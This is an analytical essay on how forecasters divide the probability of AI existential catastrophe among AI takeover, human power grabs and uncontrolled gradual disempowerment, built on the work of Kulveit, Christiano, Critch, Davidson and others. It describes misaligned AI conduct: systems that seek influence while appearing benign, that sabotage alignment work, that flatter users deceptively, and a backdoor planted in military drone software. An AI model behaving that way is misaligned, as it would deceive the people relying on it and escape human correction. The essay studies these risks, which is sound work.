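# Why AI catastrophes that leave no one in control seldom get a probability of their own

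## What it means for a catastrophe to leave no one in control

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. People who study this risk often estimate its probability, and a person's estimate is informally called their p(doom). Many also give separate probabilities for AI systems seizing power and for people using AI to seize power.

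A third part, which seldom gets a figure, is the possibility that humanity loses its influence over the future through competition and delegation, without anyone having taken control. Detailed accounts of how this could happen go back to at least 2019, so novelty is a poor explanation for the missing numbers. Discussion of coups is more fine-grained. For example, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, has a segment on how likely the different types of coup are.

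### Who holds control at the end

The simplest way to tell these outcomes apart is to look at who holds control once the catastrophe is complete.

In an AI takeover, AI systems whose goals people did not choose seize power over humanity's future. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) retells a story that a standard textbook credits to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. Someone asks an advanced AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, and the AI takes the Earth's resources to build supercomputers for the job. It ends up in control, though it has no malice toward anyone.

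In a human power grab, a person or small group uses AI to seize power illegitimately, as in a coup. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours treats this as a separate problem from AI takeover. Its *Extreme power concentration* describes the expected result as the political disempowerment of almost all humans. The few who keep their power gain everyone else's. Tom Davidson, who studies such coups, told 80,000 Hours that plotters might subvert an established army through a technical backdoor. For example, a general's staff might hide one in the AI software that runs a country's drones. The AI would then work exactly as the plotters intended, making the drones take orders from the general instead of the elected government.

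An uncontrolled outcome is a catastrophe in which humanity loses its influence over the future even though no person, group or AI system set out to take it. For example, a country might automate its government one office at a time. Software first assesses taxes, because it makes fewer mistakes than clerks, then drafts the budget, and eventually negotiates with other governments' software too fast for ministers to follow. By then, most revenue comes from automated firms. Elections continue, but the winners find that their orders make little difference. Nobody planned this, and nobody could reverse it by seizing a palace or a data centre.

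In a world that no one controls, AI systems may still make nearly all the decisions. This differs from an AI takeover because no system or alliance of systems has seized power, and none can steer the world as a whole. Some terminology doesn't separate the two. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarizes 2024 work by Bales, which describes three ways AI could disempower people: domination, where AI systems exercise power over humans; incapacitation, where they undermine people's ability to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, where they play the key role in determining humanity's future. Bales discusses all three under the heading of takeover, yet disenfranchisement could happen without any seizure of power. A probability of "takeover" or "loss of control" may therefore include some outcomes that leave no one in control, or none of them, depending on who is using the term.

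An older classification put competition in its own category. *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, a wiki page that the research group AI Impacts last edited in 2024, has four headings: malign AI agents that control the future, bad human actors empowered by AI, AI labour misdirected by accident, and destructive competition sped up by AI. The page lists conditions for the first scenario, assesses the argument for it, and describes it as apparently the most discussed. Competition gets two sentences and a link. The accident heading shows that takeovers, power grabs and uncontrolled outcomes do not cover every catastrophe, since a mishap with an AI-designed weapon could kill everyone while humans still controlled their institutions.

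Some critics hold that every uncontrolled outcome is, on close inspection, one of the other two. The three-way division is still useful because it makes clear what the dispute is about.

### What the probabilities refer to

Extinction is easier to define than an existential catastrophe that people survive. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three endpoints, which are human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent human disempowerment. In the third, humanity loses both its influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of getting it back, though people might still live in material prosperity. They insist that delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people who hand decisions to machines may keep the right to overrule them, the option of replacing them, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.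 The catastrophe is the loss of these means of regaining control. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate a numerical probability of extinction and aim instead to trace the causal steps.

How a catastrophe ends and who, if anyone, is in control are separate questions. An AI takeover might leave humans alive, and an uncontrolled outcome might end in extinction, as one of the scenarios below does. A p(doom) on its own specifies neither, and people mean different things by doom. The summary of Rob Wiblin's 2025 interview with David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, gives Duvenaud's estimate as a 70–80% chance by 2100 of "the destruction of much of what humanity values", which is a looser criterion than extinction and perhaps than the definition of existential catastrophe above.

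Breaking a p(doom) into parts calls for conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another has happened. The probability of A given B is the probability that both occur, divided by the probability of B:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to a century with neither an AI takeover nor a human power grab, and 10% to an uncontrolled outcome given such a century. If she counts an outcome as uncontrolled only when nobody has seized power, her overall probability for it is 0.7 × 0.1, or 7%. Anyone who repeats the 10% without its condition overstates that probability. If a forecaster states only a total p(doom) of 20%, her probability for an uncontrolled existential catastrophe could be anything from zero to 20%.

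### Gradual disempowerment

Uncontrolled outcomes come in three forms, which overlap in practice but have different mechanisms. One is gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. The term comes from a January 2025 paper, later presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) start by asking why large institutions serve people to the extent that they do.

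Part of their answer is explicit control, such as citizens voting and consumers choosing what to buy. The other part is that economies, states and cultures have depended on people to function, which has kept them roughly in line with what people want, even where nobody designed them to be. A firm that needs workers has to offer terms that workers will accept. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks cannot ignore all of them at once. Songs and ideas spread only if people care to repeat them.

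In this argument, AI becomes able to do the work and thinking that institutions used to get from people, and institutions adopt it because it is cheaper or better. With each replacement, they depend on people a little less, so the pressure that came from that dependence weakens. Explicit controls weaken too. A vote counts for less if officials cannot follow what the administration does, and consumer choice counts for less as people earn and spend a shrinking share of the economy's output.

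Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critical study of such scenarios, summarises what Kulveit and colleagues expect. In the economy, people lose their jobs and then their part in economic decisions. In culture, AI-generated material changes which ideas survive and may exploit human weaknesses. In politics, the end point is a bureaucratic state that AI runs effectively, with no working means of democratic participation.

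Losses in one domain then speed up losses in the others. Wealth buys political influence and shapes what people read and watch, and a changed culture alters what voters demand and customers buy. The argument depends heavily on this step, because if the domains were independent, people who had lost economic power could use the state to win it back through taxes or regulation. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they could, because the same process would be weakening their influence over the state. Past some point the loss is permanent, and it then counts as an existential catastrophe even if nobody has died from it.

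This chain involves no sudden jump in AI capability and no scheming machine. According to the interview summary, Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, makes a still stronger claim that humans could lose control of the future even if researchers solved the alignment problem, so that AI systems faithfully pursued their operators' goals. Each operator would get what they asked for, but the combined effect would still leave people without control.

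### Competitive drift and fragmented loss of control

Fragmented loss of control means that power is scattered across many AI systems and institutions, none of which can steer the whole. The best-known description is probably *What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He was arguing against the stereotype of a malicious AI that catches its makers by surprise, though he notes that none of his concerns were new.

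In the first part of his essay, he distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are hard to measure. It is easier to persuade a voter than to help them work out whom they should vote for, easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their effective control over resources. Trial and error works for the easier task in each pair because its results can be measured quickly. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it widens the existing gap between how well we can pursue the two kinds of goal. Institutions become better at achieving the measurable proxies but increasingly fail to achieve the goals those proxies stood for.

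Christiano describes how several of these stand-ins stop matching the goals they represent. Companies seek profit, eventually mostly by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Investors own shares in ever richer companies and try to use the money, but their advisers create the impression that it has an effect. The police reduce complaints by hiding their own failures. For a while people notice such problems and patch the rules. Then the system grows too complex for human reasoning to patch, the patching is left to machine trial and error, and large attempts at repair are opposed by what he calls "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals".

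In the catastrophe Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", he expects no clear moment when people recognize that they are losing control. People really will be getting richer for a time, and the forces pulling control away from them will look much like corporate lobbying does now, so informed people can honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong. Some states may try to slow the process, but they will fall behind economically and militarily. In the end, human intentions will be one force among many.

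The second part of the essay describes a "bang", in which training also produces systems that seek influence for its own sake. These systems behave well until a shock, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, sets off a chain of failures from which people cannot recover. This is much closer to an AI takeover than the first part is. Christiano sees no clean line between a stand-in that has broken down completely and a system that was never pursuing it, so both parts could happen in the same scenario. He says both follow if researchers fail to solve intent alignment, roughly the problem of getting AI to try to do what its operators want. Duvenaud's disempowerment argument depends much less on that failure, so an estimator who thinks alignment will probably succeed should lower the probability of Christiano's scenario a good deal and that of disempowerment much less.

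Competitive drift occurs when rivals each adopt what helps them win and together produce an outcome none of them wanted. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by Andrew Critch (2021), gives the fullest early description. "Multipolar" means having several powerful actors instead of one. Critch wanted to describe scenarios in which humanity dies out without any single human or machine being the cause.

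His main story, the Production Web, begins with software that helps managers run companies. Managers find that it can do nearly all their work. Companies that hold back start to lose to competitors, so they automate too. The most automated companies trade materials, construction and utilities mainly with each other, until together they can operate without outside input. Their human staff leave on generous retirement terms. Goods are plentiful and cheap, which makes it hard to show a court that anyone has suffered harm, and even worried board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are certain, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. Eventually people run out of farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

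Critch tells the story three times, always with the same ending. In the second version, engineers automate their work before managers do. In the third, banks automate themselves and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose significance. A shutdown would mean civil war, so none happens. Critch calls this kind of process a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to run its course whoever carries out the individual steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people take the lead, and if one of them wanders off, he soon rejoins the group. In the Production Web, the pressure to produce keeps the companies together in a similar way, so correcting or shutting down one of them changes little.

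The three invented stories show that the order of events hardly matters if the pressure is strong enough, though they cannot show that it would be strong enough in reality. Each detailed version is very unlikely, but the probability that some version happens could be much higher than the probability of any particular one.

Critch traces the idea further back, to the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who in 2016 described an "ascended economy" of companies that trade without humans and come to disregard human values. Critch also describes the same disaster in two ways. In the first, many agents destroy humanity, each playing a significant part but none the main one. In the second, competitive pressure gradually excludes humans from control and then drives them to extinction. He regards these descriptions as compatible, as chemistry and biology are. The first suggests giving every AI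 system a strong preference against pushing people aside, and the second suggests easing the competition.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh sorts catastrophes by the path that leads to them rather than by who is left in charge. On the decisive hypothesis, existential risk from AI comes from an abrupt, large-scale event that could cause extinction or unrecoverable decline. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse.

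She names three differences between the decisive and accumulative cases. In the decisive case, the disturbance comes from one superintelligent system, spreads everywhere at once and accelerates in one direction from the start. In the accumulative case, it comes from many ordinary AI systems, spreads through particular clusters of institutions and grows as separate problems make each other worse. Her example of the accumulative case, set in 2040, combines manipulation, insecurity, mass surveillance, economic upheaval and violations of rights, none of which would be fatal alone. Then a cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents, markets collapse, people who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

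Jedlička groups Kasirzadeh's account with that of Kulveit and colleagues as a new class of gradual scenarios. Both start slowly, but Kasirzadeh's catastrophe ends in a crash that everyone would notice, while gradual disempowerment needs no crash. Uncontrolled outcomes can also be fast, as in a set of stories that Critch's essay includes alongside the Production Web. "Accumulative" and "uncontrolled" are therefore not interchangeable, and a probability for one can't be used for the other.

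Kasirzadeh starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 account of existential risk, and quotes him as using "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in sum. A takeover or a coup fits this definition of existential catastrophe, but Christiano's whimper does not, even though humanity would lose as much of its potential.

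## Whether it is a separate outcome at all

Giving catastrophes that leave no one in control their own probability makes sense only if they are a separate outcome. Someone who thinks they are all slow AI takeovers or slow power grabs has already counted them under those headings, and a separate number would count them twice. Tom Davidson, whose work on coups came up earlier, argues for something close to this view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes he posted after spending a couple of days on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. Some of the paper's authors replied in the comments.

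Davidson finds the paper useful for thinking about two risks that people already worry about, misalignment (AI systems pursuing something other than what the people they work for want) and the concentration of power in a few human hands. He had not heard a story in which gradual disempowerment left every human powerless without misalignment and which was about as plausible as a coup or a takeover by power-seeking AI. He reasons, roughly, that if the AI is misaligned, the problem is misalignment, and otherwise the AI still serves somebody, so some people keep control even if most don't.

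Unlike the other two requirements, plausibility does not bear on whether an outcome should get a probability at all. One author pointed out that a risk can deserve attention without being as likely as the biggest ones, and Davidson edited his text to qualify the claim. An outcome that is real but unlikely should get a small probability, even if it is ten times less likely than its rivals, as Davidson guesses for the case where alignment is solved.

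Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, answered that much depends on what "aligned" means. It might mean that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts among those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. Under that definition, he thinks disempowerment can happen even if AI is aligned and power doesn't end up with a few humans. If "aligned" means that an AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, he agrees that disempowerment requires misalignment. Davidson used the first definition and still disagreed. So two forecasters could imagine the same future and classify it differently, one as a failure of alignment and the other as a failure of institutions.

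### Income from capital

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose economic influence once they can no longer earn wages. Davidson agrees about the wages but points out that people would still own capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all the income from their work goes to the people who own that capital. If they do earn wages, competition should push those wages down towards the cost of running an AI, because a company can run another copy as soon as it has the computing power. The AIs would then have nothing left to save. If their wages somehow stay high, governments can tax this income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

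Davidson also doesn't see why competition would favour AIs that own property. An owner who lets an AI make money without ever checking on it can compete with anyone and still keep the profits. He does expect severe inequality, since only a small fraction of people own much capital. He notes that this route to concentrated power differs from a coup because the elite needn't seek power. Everyone else loses influence as the elite lets markets and culture take their course.

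Kulveit replied that these protections depend heavily on the state, which has to enforce property rights and collect the taxes. Davidson asked why the state would matter more than it does now. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf said that a worker who loses her savings can still earn wages, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Everyone would be in the pensioner's position once nobody could earn a wage.

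Kulveit also doubts that receiving income on paper amounts to controlling it. His example is HM Revenue & Customs, the British tax authority, which descends from bodies that collected customs for the king from about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a lot of say over the customs and could spend the proceeds. The present king has no such say and cannot spend the revenue, though it is still nominally his. The human owners of a machine economy might end up in a similar position.

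In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud compares future owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats held the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. He adds that in 2025, when he gave the interview, an ordinary person who expected AI to be the next big thing could not invest directly in Anthropic or xAI because both were private companies, even though nobody had set out to exclude the public.

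The investment example also came up under Davidson's post, where it drew the good objection that the rules keeping ordinary people out of private companies would keep most AIs out too, so they give AIs no advantage over people. Davidson concluded that such rules concentrate wealth among the humans who are allowed to invest. The aristocrat example is weak evidence for a similar reason, since the people who overtook the aristocrats were also human. These examples show that owners can lose control of a changing economy, but not that nobody will control it.

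The argument about AI wages also has a weakness. One commenter objected that it would equally prove that companies can't grow, because competition would force them to spend everything they earn. But some companies do earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and build a lasting advantage, and some AIs might do the same. Davidson accepted that wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs, but he expected them to come close.

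### Demand for culture

Davidson applies similar reasoning to culture. AI may produce nearly everything that people read and watch, but people with money decide what to pay for. Some products will exploit human weaknesses, as he thinks TikTok already does. People who fall for them will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy the people who choose better and do well.

Davidson does credit the paper with identifying a new danger. Until now, a culture that made its members unproductive, or killed them, tended to lose out to other cultures. When AI does the work, a movement in favour of human extinction no longer has that disadvantage. He expects it to fail anyway, because its potential recruits have strong instincts against dying.

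Kulveit objected that this treats people's preferences as given, when culture largely creates them. If AI produces most of the culture, it also shapes what people want. As an example, he said that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan often influence right-wing discussion on American Twitter and even what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people behind them. Davidson replied that humans would own the AIs that produce culture, and that ideas that harm the people who hold them tend to reduce those people's influence.

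Another participant doubted that the volume of content would decide the matter. Suppose groups that favour AI rule pay for 99% of all content and groups that favour human control pay for 1%. If a small budget is enough to make content about as engaging as it can be, the 1% can compete on equal terms, and people may prefer its message. This assumes that engagement levels off quickly as spending rises, which is untested, but Kulveit's argument relies on the opposite assumption.

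Rob Wiblin put Davidson's point about demand to Duvenaud. Duvenaud accepted that there would be a market for human-friendly culture as long as humans had resources. He expects that market to be tiny compared with the culture machines produce for each other, and he fears the larger system could overrun it. While people still have votes or vetoes that matter, they will also face strong pressure to change their minds. On this account, demand protects people only while they keep their economic and political power.

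One of the paper's authors complained that Davidson had considered the economy in isolation, although the paper's main concern was that losses of human influence in the economy, culture or politics cause losses in the other two. Davidson asked why the three wouldn't instead reinforce each other for the better, since they start out in a good state. This is a fair question, and the discussion doesn't settle it. Feedback between them can strengthen human influence as well as weaken it, so a forecaster needs some other reason to expect the decline to start.

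### Leaders with honest advisers

It is much easier to see how most people could lose influence than how everyone could. Davidson counts a few leading states and companies, run by dozens of people. If researchers have solved alignment, these people can have truthful, superintelligent assistants that warn them when they are heading for disaster. He finds it hard to see how Trump, Xi and the heads of the AI companies would then compete so fiercely that they lost their own power.

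He thinks they could probably cooperate, because they would be in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other side does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. When the same players meet repeatedly, cooperation can be stable because anyone who cheats can expect to be punished later. If cooperation failed, the leaders could wait out the competition in a bunker and then control whatever their AI delegates had won.

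Kulveit thinks this picture exaggerates how much leaders control even now, because the person nominally in charge of a state or large company often serves the institution more than they direct it. He expects institutions to align their AIs with institutional interests. If the American government's AIs served the state in general, officials would approve decisions they had no real part in making, and no human would hold much power. If the AIs served the president personally instead, the republic would become a personal dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see the first outcome coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people.

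Another author described a way for leaders to lose control without being deceived. A leader might accept a deal that makes him rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which an AI takes over his domain and does as it pleases. Leaders who take such deals gain power quickly. Others then have to take them too, because a leader who loses in the short term has no future left to protect. The author insisted that this requires no misalignment. Davidson thought it did, since a leader with a fully aligned AI could hand over to one that represented his interests.

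The same author's second reply seems stronger. Aligned AI might exist but perform worse than the alternatives, in which case competition would stop people from using it. The economy would still run on misaligned systems even though researchers had solved alignment in the laboratory. The size of the performance gap then matters more than whether a solution exists, and a forecaster can at least try to estimate that gap.

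Duvenaud regards good AI advice as the biggest reason for hope, but gives two reasons why it might not be enough. First, people can all see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate. Before a world war, many people may see it coming, and their efforts to prevent it may add to the danger. Companies also grow more bureaucratic over time while everyone involved watches it happen. Second, advice does little about bad incentives. The makers of clickbait already know what they are making, but they lose viewers if they switch to something more worthwhile, and giving each of them an aligned assistant wouldn't change that.

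Second, people may not get honest advice. A government has good reason to stop AI from helping terrorists, but it may also prefer an AI that won't help anyone organise an effective protest. Duvenaud expects that the government might keep an AI that obeys it fully, while everyone else gets a restricted civilian version. This explains how citizens could lose out despite good technology. It does less to answer Davidson, who asks about the people at the top, because they would have the unrestricted version.

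Duvenaud doesn't put much weight on who is at the top. He told 80,000 Hours that what matters is whether the state's incentives match its citizens' interests, and that a human dictator who didn't need human citizens would scare him too. So he and Davidson disagree partly about what counts as a separate outcome. If a hundred people keep real power after everyone else has lost it, Davidson sees concentrated power, while Duvenaud sees much the same failure he and his colleagues described.

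A reply to Davidson observed that political leaders regularly appoint bad advisers and listen to them, so access to better advice may not change much. Davidson partly agreed and thought the point might help to separate two kinds of catastrophe. He found it less plausible that AI advisers would fail to warn of everyone's death than of a future much worse than it could have been. His argument about advisers is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that humans will go extinct than to doubt that humanity will permanently lose most of its potential. The definition of existential catastrophe covers both, so a single estimate for it doesn't show this difference.

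### Davidson's strongest version of the argument

After making these objections, Davidson tried to write the most convincing scenario he could in which everyone loses control. It has around 20 leading AI companies, with rival systems in the United States, China, the European Union and the Middle East. Hundreds of smaller firms adapt and market these systems for particular customers. The AIs are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power, and anyone who uses them gains a large competitive advantage.

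In this scenario, people gradually adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing. If an AI spends some of its time on its own projects, they decide this is fine and that they are in no position to judge. More of them come to support rights for AI, or successionism, the view that AI should eventually replace humanity. Many say they don't care what happens in 20 years. They prefer AIs that play down the danger, and they take warnings as attacks on their status. Companies give them increasingly flattering and subtly addictive products. Governments adopt whatever story justifies building more.

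Some people see the problem and keep their money invested, but they have to use the same misaligned AIs to keep up. The people who object most strongly also start fewer AI companies. In the end, anyone who wants to compete must use superintelligent systems that direct more than 99% of the value away from the user. Nobody has seized anything, and most people may still be alive.

Davidson then asks why the elites don't stop this. In this version, there are hundreds of them, and since they don't expect to die, they have less reason to act. Old grievances prevent deals that would benefit both sides. Agreements between countries are hard to verify, because one country's AI can't confirm that another country's AI will keep a promise without inspecting its code and training data. The second country refuses because it fears the inspecting AI will pass secrets home, and it would have to inspect that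 AI first to trust it.

He concludes that the scenario is coherent but that changes this large feel unlikely. Culture often changes radically because older generations die, which might no longer happen. He also expects fewer players than his scenario assumes, which would make coordination easier. And he doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of AI researchers, thinking more than a hundred times faster than humans, could spend years on the problem. If they were aligned well enough to make progress, each improvement would help with the next. If they weren't, they might be sabotaging the work, which would be the familiar danger of power-seeking AI. He counters that alignment may get harder as AI becomes more capable, and that such a society would devote little effort to it.

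Davidson also sketches a version in which researchers have solved alignment. Companies could make truthful AI but choose not to, because it would embarrass them and because customers prefer flattery. They deceive themselves about their own products, so even their owners have nobody to warn them. He found this more convincing than he had expected, though he still didn't consider it a large risk. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and he thinks this truthfulness might carry over to other questions. Companies could also keep an honest model for their own use.

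These scenarios show where Davidson's opening dilemma fails. The first relies on misalignment, but no AI seizes power in it, so it isn't an AI takeover. He calls this kind of threat distinct. A forecaster who accepts his whole argument should therefore still give an uncontrolled outcome some probability, unless "takeover" means any catastrophe to which misaligned AI contributes.

### Resistance and conflict

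Davidson thinks a slow danger gives people time to react. A coup or an AI takeover may be over before anyone can respond, but people would understand gradual disempowerment better as it unfolded. In his August 2026 critique, Jedlička goes further and argues that gradual scenarios leave out much of the reaction we would expect from history.

Jedlička's main complaint is that the accounts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only positive feedback. Positive feedback strengthens a change, while negative feedback works against it, as a thermostat does when a room gets too warm. In both accounts, each loss makes the next one easier, and the public mostly looks on. The paper by Kulveit and colleagues touches on revolt, but he reads it as assuming that AI-enhanced security forces would contain one.

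Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to poison training data, and the contract terms on AI that American screenwriters won in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. He imagines two opposing blocs, one of people whose living depends on AI and the other of people who have lost work or freedom because of it.

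He also doubts that every part of the world would follow the same path. The European Union regulates markets and protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how its economy uses AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that is global and permanent, so one large region that kept people in charge could prevent it. However, competition between regions helps drive the process in their account, and a region that held back would have to survive that competition.

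For these reasons, Jedlička writes that the probability of the gradual scenarios "appears limited". He gives no figure, and his evidence supports a weaker conclusion than he draws. Resistance lowers the probability of disempowerment only if it succeeds. The Luddites didn't stop the power loom, and he concedes that such revolts often had only short-lived direct effects. He also allows that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order or permanently set a society's path.

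In Duvenaud's version, conflict is already part of the mechanism. He expects that many people without jobs would become full-time activists, because the only way to get richer would be to persuade the government to give their group a larger basic income. With so many people free to protest, governments would feel forced to restrict them. They would also have less to lose, since the economy would no longer need people to move about and work. He mentions the Canadian truckers who drove to the capital and honked for weeks over a vaccine requirement, which people couldn't do in an automated economy because no one would have a big truck to protest with.

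Jedlička's and Davidson's objections would change a forecast differently. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 12% probability of an uncontrolled existential catastrophe. Davidson might persuade her that a few people keep control in two-thirds of those futures. She would move 8 percentage points to the category of concentrated power, but her p(doom) would stay the same if she counted a permanent oligarchy as an existential catastrophe. Jedlička might persuade her instead that people revolt in half of the original futures. Her p(doom) would then fall by up to 6 points, depending on how often the revolts restored human influence, since some might end in a dictatorship or in a war from which nobody recovered.

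### Which event gets the credit

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the most likely future is some gradual disempowerment followed by something much faster. In this scenario, people lose touch with state institutions or much of the military becomes automated, and then there is a coup, a failure of alignment, or an unforeseen takeover by an unfamiliar kind of government. He and his co-authors wanted to show that control could be lost even without this last step, but he thinks the last step will probably happen.

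The erosion makes the seizure easier. Today, if someone announces on the radio that he is the new president, people can phone soldiers they know to ask whether it's true. The plotters also have to win over many commanders and soldiers, any of whom might refuse. If a few administrators control a robot army, there are no soldiers to phone or persuade. Anyone recording the catastrophe would probably still call it a coup, although years of erosion had made it possible.

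An invented example shows how much the choice of label matters. It has 100 equally likely futures, all ending in existential catastrophe. AI systems seize power abruptly in 30 of them and after a long erosion of human influence in 20. People seize power abruptly in 15 and after a long erosion in another 15. In the last 20, human influence erodes until none is left, and nobody seizes power or ends up in control.

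| How the future ends | Began abruptly | Began with erosion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Human power grab | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| No one in control | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Sorting these futures by who ends up in control gives 50 AI takeovers, 30 power grabs and 20 uncontrolled outcomes. Sorting them by the process that began them puts 55 under erosion, made up of the 20 uncontrolled outcomes and the 35 futures in which erosion leads to a seizure of control. Two forecasters could agree about every one of the 100 futures and still report 20% and 55% as the share due to gradual disempowerment. Adding the 50 and the 30 from the first method to the 55 from the second would give a total of 135.

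The 20 counts the futures that end with no one in control. The 55 is more relevant to someone deciding whether to work on protecting human influence, though it probably overstates what that work could achieve. Erosion came before the seizure in 35 futures, but it may not have caused every seizure. If 10 of those seizures would have happened anyway, halting the erosion would remove at most 45 catastrophes. The 20 is low partly because seizures cut erosion short, so preventing seizures could make uncontrolled outcomes more common.

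In the interview, Wiblin asked Duvenaud to divide his probability of doom between acute and gradual disempowerment, but Duvenaud gave a single total. Someone who expects the mixed case has no obvious way to divide that total without first deciding how to classify the 35.

The bottom row of outcomes could be divided too. Suppose that in 12 of the 20 futures without a seizure, a few owners could still direct their AI systems. Davidson would count those 12 as concentrated power, which would leave 8 with no one in control. The 12 wouldn't be power grabs, because the owners only kept what they had while everyone else lost influence.

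## Saying when such a catastrophe has occurred

Forecasters who agree on how to classify an outcome still need a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether it has happened. Decision analysts check such rules with the clairvoyance test, which asks whether a clairvoyant who knows every future fact but won't interpret a vague question could answer. "Will Paris be hot next July?" fails because she would have to ask what counts as hot, while "Will this weather station in Paris record more than 35°C next July?" passes. Anyone who gives a probability for the vague version has to guess what the questioner means as well as what the weather will be.

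A question about an AI takeover needs some work before a clairvoyant could answer it. She would want to know what counts as seizing power, and whether it matters if a few islands still govern themselves. But the question can refer to events that she can look up, such as the day when the world's largest armies stopped obeying their governments and started obeying AI systems. A coup is even easier to define. If a general's staff use a backdoor to take over a country's drones, the drones stop taking orders from the elected government at a specific hour. Some cases remain hard, such as a president who postpones an election during an emergency and never holds it, but a short list of conditions would settle most of them.

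In the country described earlier, which automates its government one office at a time, she knows every tax assessment and every order a minister gave, along with its result. She can name the year when software first drafted the budget and the last year when a minister changed a figure in it. She still can't say whether the people had lost their influence by 2045, because the question doesn't specify which of these facts would count as losing it. Christiano's point that there may be no clear moment of loss applies even to her.

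The outcome can be real even without a precise threshold. There is no agreed number of hairs at which a man becomes bald, but some men are bald. Likewise, humans have clearly lost influence if none of their decisions has any effect. The long stretch before that point is harder to classify. To ask a question the clairvoyant could answer, someone has to choose how much influence must be lost, whose influence it must be, how long the loss must last, and whether it still counts if people live well.

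### How much influence, and of what kind

Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number from 0, where people have no meaningful influence, to 1, where their influence is strong and effective. They present the scale as showing direction and don't claim to have calibrated it. They also set no threshold, so a score of 0.4 has no agreed meaning, and nobody can say whether a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 is as large as one from 0.4 to 0.2.

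They say the number should track whether people have the practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates. People needn't supervise every action or understand every part of a system. An assessor could turn some of this into factual questions for the clairvoyant. For instance, of the last hundred times a legislature voted to change what an automated agency was doing, how often did the agency's behaviour change?

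Even with a perfect measure of human influence, people could disagree about how far it must fall before it counts as lost. Suppose a statistical office publishes the human share of consequential decisions every year, and everyone trusts its figures. The share is 90% in 2030 and falls by 4 percentage points a year. Ana thinks humanity has lost its influence once the share reaches 50%, which happens in 2040. Ben thinks the share has to fall to 10%, which happens in 2050. They therefore disagree about whether humanity will have lost its influence by 2045, when the share is 30%.

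The same thing happens when Ana and Ben are uncertain. Suppose they both think the share is equally likely to fall by 2, 4 or 6 points a year.

| Fall per year | Human share in 2045 | Ana's threshold of 50% reached? | Ben's threshold of 10% reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 60% | No | No |
| 4 points | 30% | Yes | No |
| 6 points | 0% | Yes | Yes |

Ana's probability is two in three and Ben's is one in three. Anyone who saw only those numbers would conclude that Ana was more pessimistic about AI, although they expect the same things to happen.

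The example also assumes that the office knows how to count decisions. Setting a country's interest rates and reordering milk for a supermarket are both decisions. If AI takes over all the small decisions and none of the large ones, humans will make only a tiny share of the total, even though they still make nearly all the decisions that matter most. The office would therefore have to weight decisions by importance, and two reasonable sets of weights could give dates decades apart for crossing the same threshold.

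A single share also combines different kinds of influence. The philosopher Adam Bales's division into domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement, mentioned earlier, helps separate them. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) focuses mainly on AI systems that actively seize power. He sets aside the possibility that AI might instead make the world too complex for people to understand and shape, but his distinctions are useful for that case too.

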